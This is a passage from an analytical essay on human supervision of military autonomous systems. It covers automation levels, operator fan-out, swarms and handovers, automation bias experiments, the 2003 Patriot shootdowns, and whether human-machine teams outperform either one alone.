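Engineers divide these roles more finely. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses five roles from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Monitoring is observing, and instructing and intervening are controlling. Planning is partly the job of whoever employs the system. Learning does not clearly fit any of the three roles, but someone has to do it before the next mission.

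Observing, controlling and employing a system can be entirely separate roles. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines two F-35 pilots who lose contact with headquarters on their way to attack a hardened building. They weigh their fuel, the threats and the risk to people nearby, decide to continue by a different route, and release missiles that refine their own approach and aim-point. Once the pilots turn for home, their contribution is the decision to release the missiles. The landmine is an older example. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that even a mine can count as autonomous in soldiers' loose sense of the word, because it reacts to its surroundings and needs no oversight. Whoever lays the mine employs it, but nobody controls it afterwards.

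Observing and controlling overlap. A person with a stop button has some control, but she will use it well only if she has been observing the system closely enough to know when to press it.

### Ten levels and four functions

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. Sheridan revised it in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. The table below shows the version in the Army review by Chen and colleagues, with an added last column for the role each level leaves to the person.

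| Level | What the computer does | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Controlling everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Controlling, with advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Controlling, with advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Controlling, with advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Controlling by consent |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Observing, with a brief chance to control |
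| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | Observing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Observing, for those who ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to | Observing what the computer reports |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

Levels 5 and 6 are the in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements. Each step up to level 7 gives the computer more of the decision. At level 7 the computer makes the whole decision, and the steps above that mostly reduce what the person finds out. An observer can do the job properly at level 7, but at level 9 he depends on the designers having anticipated what he would want to know.

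Like the loop labels, a level describes a single function better than a whole system, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. These correspond roughly to the steps of Boyd's cycle, and each can have its own level. In the suspected missile launcher example, the drone might search at level 7, and its classifier might label vehicles without human approval. The software might then recommend a strike at level 4, and the missile might guide itself at level 10. Calling the whole system "fairly autonomous" would hide the fact that a person can still prevent the strike, but only when the decision is selected.

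The scale does not include employing, because it starts after somebody has given the machine a job. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that, as long as AI remains narrow, every machine will act because a human set it a task. So someone still employs a level-10 weapon. A person who confines it to an empty stretch of sea for one hour may have more say over the result than an officer who approves strikes at level 5 with ten seconds for each.

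One person can also have different roles for different functions of the same aircraft. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues treat the operator's job as a set of nested control loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next steers it along a route, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload, such as a camera or a weapon. An operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the outer loops, so an air force that wants one person to run several aircraft has to automate the innermost loop first and then work outwards.

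Visser illustrates this with a scenario in which a mission commander in an F-35 leads several MQ-28 Ghost Bats, uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with crewed fighters, against enemy air defences. The commander observes the Ghost Bats as they hold formation and search for radars by themselves. When a new threat appears, their software recommends a different formation and different sensor tasks. The commander controls them by checking the recommendation against the mission's priorities, setting limits and approving it. The commander employs them by deciding the order of the attack and keeping the authority to use weapons. All this happens within perhaps a minute, while the commander is also responsible for the F-35.

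### How many systems one person can run

Whether the commander could manage two Ghost Bats or ten depends largely on interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to set a system right, and neglect time, which is how long the system then works acceptably without her. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis describe a cycle in which the operator raises a robot's performance above a threshold, leaves it, and comes back when its performance has declined.

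Suppose a drone needs two minutes of attention and then manages for eight. After setting up the first drone, the operator has eight free minutes, which is enough for four more drones at two minutes each. When she finishes with the fifth, the first needs her again. The number she can run, which engineers call *fan-out*, is therefore:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of eight minutes and an interaction time of two, this gives 8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5 drones. If each drone needs eight minutes of interaction, it gives 8 ÷ 8 + 1 = 2. In the first case, designers can raise the number to nine by either doubling the neglect time to sixteen minutes or halving the interaction time to one minute.

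The formula describes the ideal case, in which no two drones need the operator at once. Suppose that, as she begins her second round, the first drone flies into a narrow valley and takes eight minutes of her time instead of two. The other four reach the end of their neglect time while she is busy, and each has waited six minutes by the time she gets to it. During that wait, a drone following a vehicle may lose track of it, though a drone circling a field may be unaffected.

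*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* identifies three sources of waiting. The operator needs time to remember what a drone was doing before she can instruct it, drones queue while she deals with others, and some wait because she has lost track of the situation and does not realise that they need her. A simple correction adds the waiting time to the interaction time:

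fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the operator in the example spends two minutes reorienting herself before each two-minute interaction, she can control three drones instead of five. In the paper's simulation of identical, independent aircraft, accounting for all three kinds of waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, enough to reduce a prediction of twelve aircraft to four. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. This makes sense because a drone can wait indefinitely if nobody notices that it needs help, whereas the operator eventually gets to those in a queue.

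Telling the operator which machine needs attention should therefore help, and Sycara and Lewis report experiments on how to do it. Participants ran simulated search-and-rescue robots that got stuck or failed in other ways. They did better when the robots announced their problems, but worse with a display that showed one request at a time, in order of arrival, than with one that showed the whole list. In a second experiment, the robots had four kinds of failure that took different times to repair, and the software directed the operator to the quickest repair first. This method matched the full list and beat order of arrival on three measures, although two of the improvements fell just short of statistical significance. Participants also missed fewer victims than with the full list. Software can apparently direct a person's attention usefully, provided it follows a sensible rule.

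Sycara and Lewis cite data in which each robot's performance declines smoothly as the team grows, without the sudden drop that the fan-out formula implies at its calculated limit. Operators seem to adjust by giving each robot extra attention when things are quiet and leaving it longer when they are busy. An army deciding how many drones one soldier can run therefore also has to decide how much decline in each drone's performance it will accept.

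### Why the published numbers range from one to a hundred

In 2016 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and QinetiQ tested how many systems an operator could actively deal with at once. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that operators could handle four or five, as long as none needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching four video feeds from drones circling areas of interest, for example. But flying one aircraft through complex terrain while avoiding threats took all of an operator's attention, and they ignored their other systems, intentionally or not.

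Experiments with other tasks produced higher figures. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reports that people who directed search robots by setting waypoints were at or over their limit with twelve. The Army review by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment in which participants redirected missiles in flight while messages interrupted them, and could handle sixteen before their performance fell. That is close to the seventeen aircraft that air traffic controllers managed well in other studies. But under time pressure, participants in the missile experiment often sent a missile that was good enough for the target even though a better one was available.

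The Ministry says trials have demonstrated its figure of eighty or more for a swarm that appears to its operator as a single entity. It credits the figure to *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams* (Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues, 2006), which it dates to 2004. The paper is about the wide area search munition, a cross between a drone and a bomb that could scout, relay messages or destroy a target by flying into it. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment* describes a joint project with the University of Pittsburgh to let a few operators control large teams of these weapons. The project's Air Force sponsors imagined hundreds or thousands of them in the air at once. In a related paper, *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*, Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004) used 200 to demonstrate algorithms that share information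 and assign roles within the group.

In that work, software did the coordinating that would otherwise have overwhelmed an operator. The UK Ministry of Defence does not report what the operators of the eighty drones had to do, how often they stepped in, or what counted as effective control. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a soldier who manages five drones today could manage eighty with a better screen.

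Sycara and Lewis explain why the two numbers measure different things. They borrow a notation that computer scientists use for how the work in a calculation grows with its size:

- If *n* robots work independently, the operator repeats the same actions for each, and her effort grows in proportion to their number, written O(*n*). Approving targets one by one is like this.
- If she draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves, her effort is the same for ten robots or a thousand, written O(1).
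- If the robots depend on each other and she has to coordinate them herself, her effort grows faster than their number, written O(>*n*). When two robots push a box, correcting one means correcting the other, which then disturbs the first.

The fan-out formula applies only to independent robots. It would badly overestimate how many aircraft one person could bring to the same target at the same moment, because delaying one aircraft means replanning the rest. It doesn't apply to a swarm either, since the operator manages the swarm as a single unit.

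The operator can direct more machines this way, but she has less control over them. Sycara and Lewis point out that people find it hard to influence a running swarm because designers fix most of its behaviour in advance. She can tell the whole swarm to go somewhere else, but she may have no way to tell one member to spare one house. In the terms used above, she still employs the swarm but has given up most of the controlling.

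How much a human operator can still add depends on the surroundings. Sycara and Lewis had 32 people help a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. Some selected groups of robots and gave them orders, while others placed beacons that influenced any robot nearby. On open ground, an algorithm written for the task outperformed both methods. Among walls and obstacles, the people who selected groups outperformed the algorithm. This fits the Ministry's expectation that people will keep an advantage in cluttered places, although the robots were simple and the simulation did not include enemy fire.

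More recent work has used real vehicles. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study in which one person supervised a hundred ground and air robots in urban surroundings. The study was part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The person's role was supervisory because nobody could steer a hundred robots through a town individually.

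The evidence for uncrewed combat aircraft is thinner. Visser's Ghost Bat scenario is hypothetical, like the article's other two, so it shows how an air force might divide the roles but not whether a pilot could fill them under fire. Visser also cites Have Raider, a demonstration in which an uncrewed aircraft planned and flew strike missions, kept formation with a crewed one and reacted to changing threats, but the account comes from Lockheed Martin, which has an interest in the result. The article's most striking recent operation involved much less autonomy. According to a 2025 report, a Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun held off Russian troops for several months under remote control by a person. Although Ukraine was short of soldiers, the robot was valuable because it kept its operator out of the line of fire, not because it let one person do the work of many.

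### Changing the level and handing over control

Since one demanding drone can take all of an operator's attention, a fixed level of automation will often be wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends *variable autonomy*, which lets people raise or lower a system's level during a mission. An operator who needs to concentrate on one drone can "park" the others on low-risk tasks that they can do alone. In the earlier example, she could set four drones to circle somewhere safe before the fifth entered the valley, although they would still make no progress with their own tasks.

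The Ministry adds the condition that the parked systems must warn her early enough to understand the problem, decide and act. This is difficult because automated systems tend to request help at the moments of greatest stress, when a person who has not been paying attention is least ready to give it. The Ministry also notes that when each operator has more machines, any drop in their reliability quickly reduces trust, and distrust adds to the operator's workload. If the operator in the example starts checking each drone after four minutes instead of eight, her fan-out falls from five to three, even if none has gone wrong.

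Her other option is to give the difficult drone to somebody else. The Ministry wants machines to form a shared pool, so that whoever understands the situation best can take over the most suitable one and release it afterwards. If only one operator can control a drone, it is useless to a patrol while that operator's attention is elsewhere. Operators can also share just part of a system. In the Ministry's example, a watchkeeper in an operations room should never be able to fly a complex aircraft by pressing a button. But with permission, he could briefly take over its camera while the pilot keeps flying, turn it towards a target and show the pilot where to look. The Ministry also wants each machine to have an owner who tracks who has borrowed it.

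Lee and colleagues tested a simple form of pooling by having pairs of operators run 24 search robots, either with twelve each or with all 24 shared. The pairs who divided the robots searched slightly more ground but found no more victims. A possible reason is that sharing made each person keep track of twice as many robots and of what the other operator was doing. These operators were doing the same job with the same robots, whereas the Ministry's case concerns people who see different parts of a battle, so the experiment doesn't settle that case. It does suggest that an army should not expect pooling alone to bring efficiency.

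A handover also has to transfer what the first operator knew. In an illustration in the British Army document, the status label for a robot with a heavy machine gun shows 18 hours of charge, 80 per cent of its ammunition and the words "engagement authorised". The charge and ammunition levels are enough for an observer. A soldier who takes control also needs to know who authorised the engagement, against what and until when, and the label shows none of this. If a family came home to their farmhouse ten minutes ago and only the previous operator saw them, the new one may inherit an authorisation that no longer makes sense.

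### People as handlers

Wood compares opaque AI systems to military dogs and would call the people who work with them "handlers" instead of "users" or "deployers". A user expects a tool to do what it is meant to do. But Wood defines artificial intelligence as a capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and a system that adapts on incomplete information will rarely be fully predictable.

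A handler has all three roles at once. He observes the dog, controls it by voice or leash, and decides whether to use a dog at all. Wood gives an example of that last decision. A regular unit at war with a similar army may have good reason to trust a highly lethal drone, while peacekeepers have good reason to distrust it, because it suits only the first mission. Testing the drone alone could not show whether a particular unit should trust it. Wood also argues that a system that strikes less reliably may be more ethical if it misses opportunities because its designers made it hold back near civilians. A handler would need to know about that restraint, just as he would need to know that a dog will not bite a child.

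Wood concedes that machines differ from animals in many ways and offers the comparison as a starting point, to be cut back where it does not fit. It needs substantial changes where several people are involved with one machine. One person usually holds a dog's leash, so it is clear who is responsible for the dog. In a headquarters, a commander may employ a drone that a second person controls and a third observes, and a contractor may have changed its software the week before. Calling all of them handlers does not establish which of them is responsible for recalling the drone.

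The number of drones is also a problem, because handling depends on long acquaintance and nobody gets to know eighty drones as individuals, particularly if the swarm appears on the screen as one object. The shared pool makes this worse, since a soldier may borrow a drone for ninety seconds and never see it again. Wood's longer-term aim, for people to come to regard these systems as collaborators, also risks bringing back the confusion about blame that the word "teammate" causes.

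Machines have an advantage over dogs here because copies of the same program behave alike. A soldier who has learned how one drone behaves in fog has learned something about every drone with that software. However, the drones also share the program's faults. A hundred drones running one version may well make the same mistake on the same afternoon, which a hundred dogs are unlikely to do, so an operator who has to call back one drone should consider calling back the rest.

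## How well people supervise machines

The fan-out formula assumes that an operator who turns back to a drone will understand what is wrong and know what to do. Planners make a similar assumption whenever they move people from doing a task to watching a machine do it. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s. They have found that people supervise worst under the conditions that good automation creates: long quiet periods, rare faults and little practice at the task itself.

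### Three ways supervision fails

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not work out how to automate. People are usually left to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

People become worse at monitoring machines as their attention declines. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed faint signals, had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and respond whenever it made a double step. Within about half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double steps. A reliable machine makes this worse, because operators who keep finding nothing wrong check less often, and they keep doing so when nothing bad follows.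 An alarm can help, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm itself failed. She also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees normal readings until the controller reaches its limit.

People who supervise automation also lose some of their own skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. This is a problem for an army that expects its people to contribute mainly by thinking, because the pilots' cognitive skills faded before their manual ones. In *Artificial Intelligence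 and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson make a similar argument about moral judgement. They argue from Aristotle, without offering data, that officers acquire practical wisdom by deliberating and so lose it by habitually deferring to software.

Control returns to the person when the task is hardest. Suppose software sorts a hundred radar tracks and passes on the two it cannot classify. A person who had sorted all hundred would reach those two with plenty of practice on the easy ones and a current picture of the sky. A supervisor who sees only the two has neither. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an air defence crew may have only a minute.

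### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can engage them with much or little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. As it descended, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label were broad because programmers had based them on such missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew saw what looked like a missile heading for their radar. Their one ready check was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft replies automatically.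 The Tornado did not reply, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure in its IFF equipment, which had seemed to the aircrew to be working.

The battery was also operating in what the army calls autonomous mode, meaning that it was cut off from the wider air defence network, not that it fired by itself. Its communications equipment was missing, so nobody with a fuller picture of the airspace could tell the crew about a returning Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* notice.

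*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed their rules but criticised the rules. The contributory factors in the minister's summary to Parliament included the failed IFF, the wide classification criteria, and rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft (Hansard, 2004).

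On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because nearby radars were interfering with each other. A headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the system was in an automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. People had approved a wrong classification in the first incident, whereas here they gave an order without realising that it would make the system fire.

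Early in 2004, a team from the Army Research Laboratory began investigating the Patriot incidents. Michael Vane, the general who requested the work, was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot training drilled crews in routines when they needed the expertise to question an ambiguous track. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. If he is right, being on the loop depends on a person's competence as well as on having a means to intervene.

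The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had completed their training, but it had taught them to recognise generic threats, not how to spot false alarms. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the software recognises every real anti-radiation missile and mislabels only one friendly flight in 5,000. Over 20,000 friendly flights, it will raise four false alarms. If the enemy fires one such missile during that period, four of the five alarms will be friendly aircraft, even though the software correctly identifies 99.98 per cent of friendly flights. A crew who have only practised against real missiles have no reason to suspect that most alarms are false.

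The crew in the Tornado shootdown did check, by the one means they had, but that check failed too, so automation bias alone does not explain the accident. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, uses the Patriot cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents that look like human error. This explanation is compatible with Hawley's. Programmers set the broad criteria, commanders wrote the rules, and the crew had too little training and information to make up for flaws in either.

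### What experiments show about reliance

People advised by a machine can rely on it too much, accepting wrong advice they could have caught, or too little, rejecting advice that was better than their own judgement. Researchers call the first failure *automation bias* and the second *algorithm aversion*. An experiment has to measure both, because a crew that ignored every recommendation would show no automation bias but might still make poor decisions.

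In the largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an adviser gave a second opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

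Horowitz and Kahn found, as they had expected, that reliance on AI rose and then fell with knowledge of it. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little. But some of those who switched were correcting a mistake, so switching does not always indicate automation bias. The average participant also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. More tellingly, among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of decisions about advice that were right rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased, so knowledge seems to have helped them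 judge when to follow it.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a harder task with higher imagined stakes. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children. The robot told participants that it could be wrong, and it disagreed with them at random half the time.

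In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3 per cent. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent online, where it was lower than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

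Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the results support the term, but it is less clear that participants were foolish. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, nobody told them afterwards who had been right, and they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given what they believed, deferring made sense. Their mistake was to assume that an untested machine was competent, and a unit could make the same mistake with newly delivered software.

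### Cadets and officers

Results from lay people might not apply to soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that, when the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the comparison group about 18 per cent.

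The cadets also responded to differences between advisers roughly as sensible users would. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues do not claim that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets started out better at the task, answering 77 per cent correctly in practice against 52 per cent for the comparison group. They also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later than the comparison group. The gap remains when the model controls for practice scores and AI background, but people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways.

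The paper's figures for distrust are harder to accept. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that both groups were much more likely to dismiss good advice than to follow bad advice. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The paper counts 1,592, so its total seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the participant. If so, participants who were right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. This problem does not affect the comparison of over-reliance, but the experiment provides little evidence of how common unjustified distrust is.

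Distrusting a machine that is right can cost lives. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that output with their own wrong judgement. Ding lists the same disaster as a case of badly developed software. Both could be right if the system held the correct information but presented it in a way that a frightened crew could misread.

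Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied trust that had time to develop by having 62 American cadets work for three months in a simulated command post with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot with an animated face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war in which saving more civilians meant more deaths overall. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person changed their answers. When it then advised the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original answer, and most of the others ended up more protective of civilians.

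The advice clearly influenced people, but there was no group without advice, so it is hard to say how many would have changed their answers anyway. Cadets' statements about trust also didn't match their behavior well. Several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the group advised by the robot changed their answers about as often as the other group.

### Whether human-like machines win more trust

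People might trust a machine with a face or a conversational voice more than they should. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, gives reasons to expect this of soldiers in particular. People explain unfamiliar things by analogy with other people, whom they know best. They do this more when they badly need to predict what the thing will do, or when they are lonely. A soldier far from home who depends on an opaque machine for survival meets all three conditions. Johnson calls much of his discussion speculative because few unclassified studies deal with military settings.

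The experiments so far suggest that making a machine more humanlike has a small effect on how people respond to it. Holbrook and colleagues found no difference between a life-sized robot in the room and the same robot projected on a screen. Online, participants reversed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9 per cent with a talking machine that had no human shape, and 65.1 per cent with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box. Conversation may have added three or four percentage points, and the human shape added nothing. Participants' beliefs about the robot's intelligence mattered more. Tossell and colleagues detected no difference even between a robot and a real person, but their study had only 62 cadets and could easily have missed a modest difference.

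People still changed their minds about two times in three in response to a plain text box, so removing a machine's human-like face probably won't stop soldiers from over-trusting it. A human-like machine might have more influence in tasks that involve reading other people, such as negotiating or judging a stranger's intentions, but these experiments did not test such tasks.

Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, is more concerned with complacency. He compares soldiers who overrate a machine to drivers who drove faster and closer to the car in front once they had anti-lock brakes. He also suggests that people feel less responsible for a result when they can blame a human-like partner. If so, a friendly interface might do harm by making people put in less effort, and a test of whether they follow advice would not detect this.

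### How far the results carry over to war

None of these percentages predicts how often a targeting officer will accept a bad recommendation. The participants were members of the public, students or cadets. They worked alone and knew that nobody would die. An officer can often ask a colleague, call for another sensor or wait.

Some differences between the experiments and military practice probably make human supervision look worse than it is, and others make it look better. The advice in these studies was wrong about half the time, and an army would not field a classifier that bad. However, a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose software has been right for six months may check it less than someone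 new to it would. The surveys also lasted only minutes, too short for attention to decline or skills to fade. Kahn and colleagues could not measure failures to act when a machine raised no alarm either, so the experiments leave most of the problems Bainbridge described untested.

Research with serving officers has mostly concerned attitudes. In *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 Australian Army officers, from major to major general, about what they expected of automation. Such interviews help to explain which systems an army will adopt. They are weak evidence of how officers will act in practice, since the cadets who distrusted the robot's morals followed its advice anyway.

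The experiments better support the narrower claim that people who are unsure of themselves will often defer to a machine they have no particular reason to trust, even when they believe that lives depend on the answer. War does not make this less likely, because it leaves people unsure. Whether deferring makes the combined decision worse depends on how good the machine is.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

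Nearly everyone, including Johnson, recommends training, but its content matters. In the nine-country survey, people who knew a little about AI followed it more than people who knew nothing. If learning a little has the same effect on an individual, a half-day familiarisation course could increase over-reliance. The survey cannot show whether it does, because it compared different people at one moment. The Patriot inquiry points to practice with false alarms and ambiguous tracks drawn from the actual theatre. This fits the review by Lyell and Coiera, since exercises in which the software sometimes fails should keep people checking. The West Point result is encouraging but doesn't identify which part of a cadet's education helped, if any did.

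Explaining a machine's output does not always help people supervise it. Kahn and colleagues report from existing research that the most effective designs make users examine the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a targeting display that labels an object "launcher, because of long chassis and raised tube" may persuade an officer without helping her rule out a decoy, which would have both features. A prompt to compare the object with last week's photograph would give her a way to check the label.

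Another option is to delay the advice. Holbrook and colleagues point to *cognitive forcing*, in which the software makes people think first, for example by withholding its recommendation until they have recorded their own answer or asked for it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced over-reliance when people planned healthy meals, but participants liked the most effective versions least. Forcing also doesn't eliminate over-reliance. Everyone in Holbrook's experiments had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it.

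Some people took displayed uncertainty into account. The cadets adjusted to the description of how well tested the adviser was. In the nine-country survey, people with more trust in AI responded to it, while those with little trust barely did. That description applied to the adviser as a whole, whereas a confidence score applies to a single target and helps only if it matches how often the software is right. If software marks a hundred vehicles as launchers, each with 90 per cent confidence, about ninety should turn out to be launchers. An enemy who builds good decoys can suddenly make the scores unreliable.

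Workload monitoring uses signals such as heart rate, eye movements or brain activity to detect when an operator is overloaded, so that the machine can take on more of the work or slow the task down. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell found in 2007 that giving help at these moments improved performance in a simulated task with uncrewed aircraft. However, much of the danger in supervision comes from operators having too little to do, in which case the machine needs to hand work back to them.

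In a 1996 flight simulation, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues temporarily returned an automated task to the participants, who were then better at noticing the automation's failures once it resumed. Bainbridge had already recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or regular simulator practice where the real process was too risky. Of these remedies, only practice without the machine acts directly on both fading skills and wandering attention.

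Manual practice may not rid people of errors they learned from a machine. In three experiments, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. In the third, the errors did not decline over successive trials and spread to ambiguous cases, as if participants had learned a wrong rule. An analyst who has spent a year approving a classifier's mistakes may confidently reproduce them by hand. Manual practice therefore needs to begin before people have learned the job from the software, with an instructor who knows the right answers.

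All of this takes time from people the automation was meant to free. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might require the most operator training. An army that buys targeting software to replace forty analysts will find it hard to justify having the remaining five spend a day a week doing the work by hand.

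## Whether people and machines together decide better than either alone

A day a week of manual practice is easier to justify if people and software together decide better than the software would alone. Researchers say a team has *complementarity* when it outperforms both its best person and its machine, each working alone. Planners often assume that teams have it, and they often cite a chess tournament as an example.

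### What happened to chess teams

The UK Ministry of Defence opens its case for teaming with a 2005 chess competition that people and computers could enter in any combination. Some grandmasters entered with strong computers, but the winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, credited their skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

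This was one tournament, and the result doesn't show how much the two amateurs contributed. Part of their advantage may have come from comparing three machines, which software could also do.

The example is also dated. In 2005 chess programs still had weaknesses that a good player could recognise, such as misjudging blocked positions. Programs now easily beat the best players, and tournaments in the 2005 format, known as freestyle chess, have become rare. The nearest equivalent is correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move and may consult programs. The great majority of games in its top events are now draws. People may still help by choosing an opening or telling the program where to search longer, but they seldom change the result.

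The Ministry calls chess a cautionary tale about reading too much into a computer's victory, and the same caution applies to the amateurs' victory. If the 2005 result is evidence about war, so is the later history of chess, which suggests that a team's advantage lasts only while the machine has faults that a person can spot. War is probably too different from chess for either to be strong evidence, because commanders work with hidden information, an enemy who cheats and no agreed score.

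### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose software labels 100 vehicles and gets 90 right. An officer reviews every label, correcting five of the ten errors but wrongly changing nine of the correct labels. The team ends with 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 right, four fewer than the software alone. If the officer would have got 80 right unaided, the team still does better than she would have alone.

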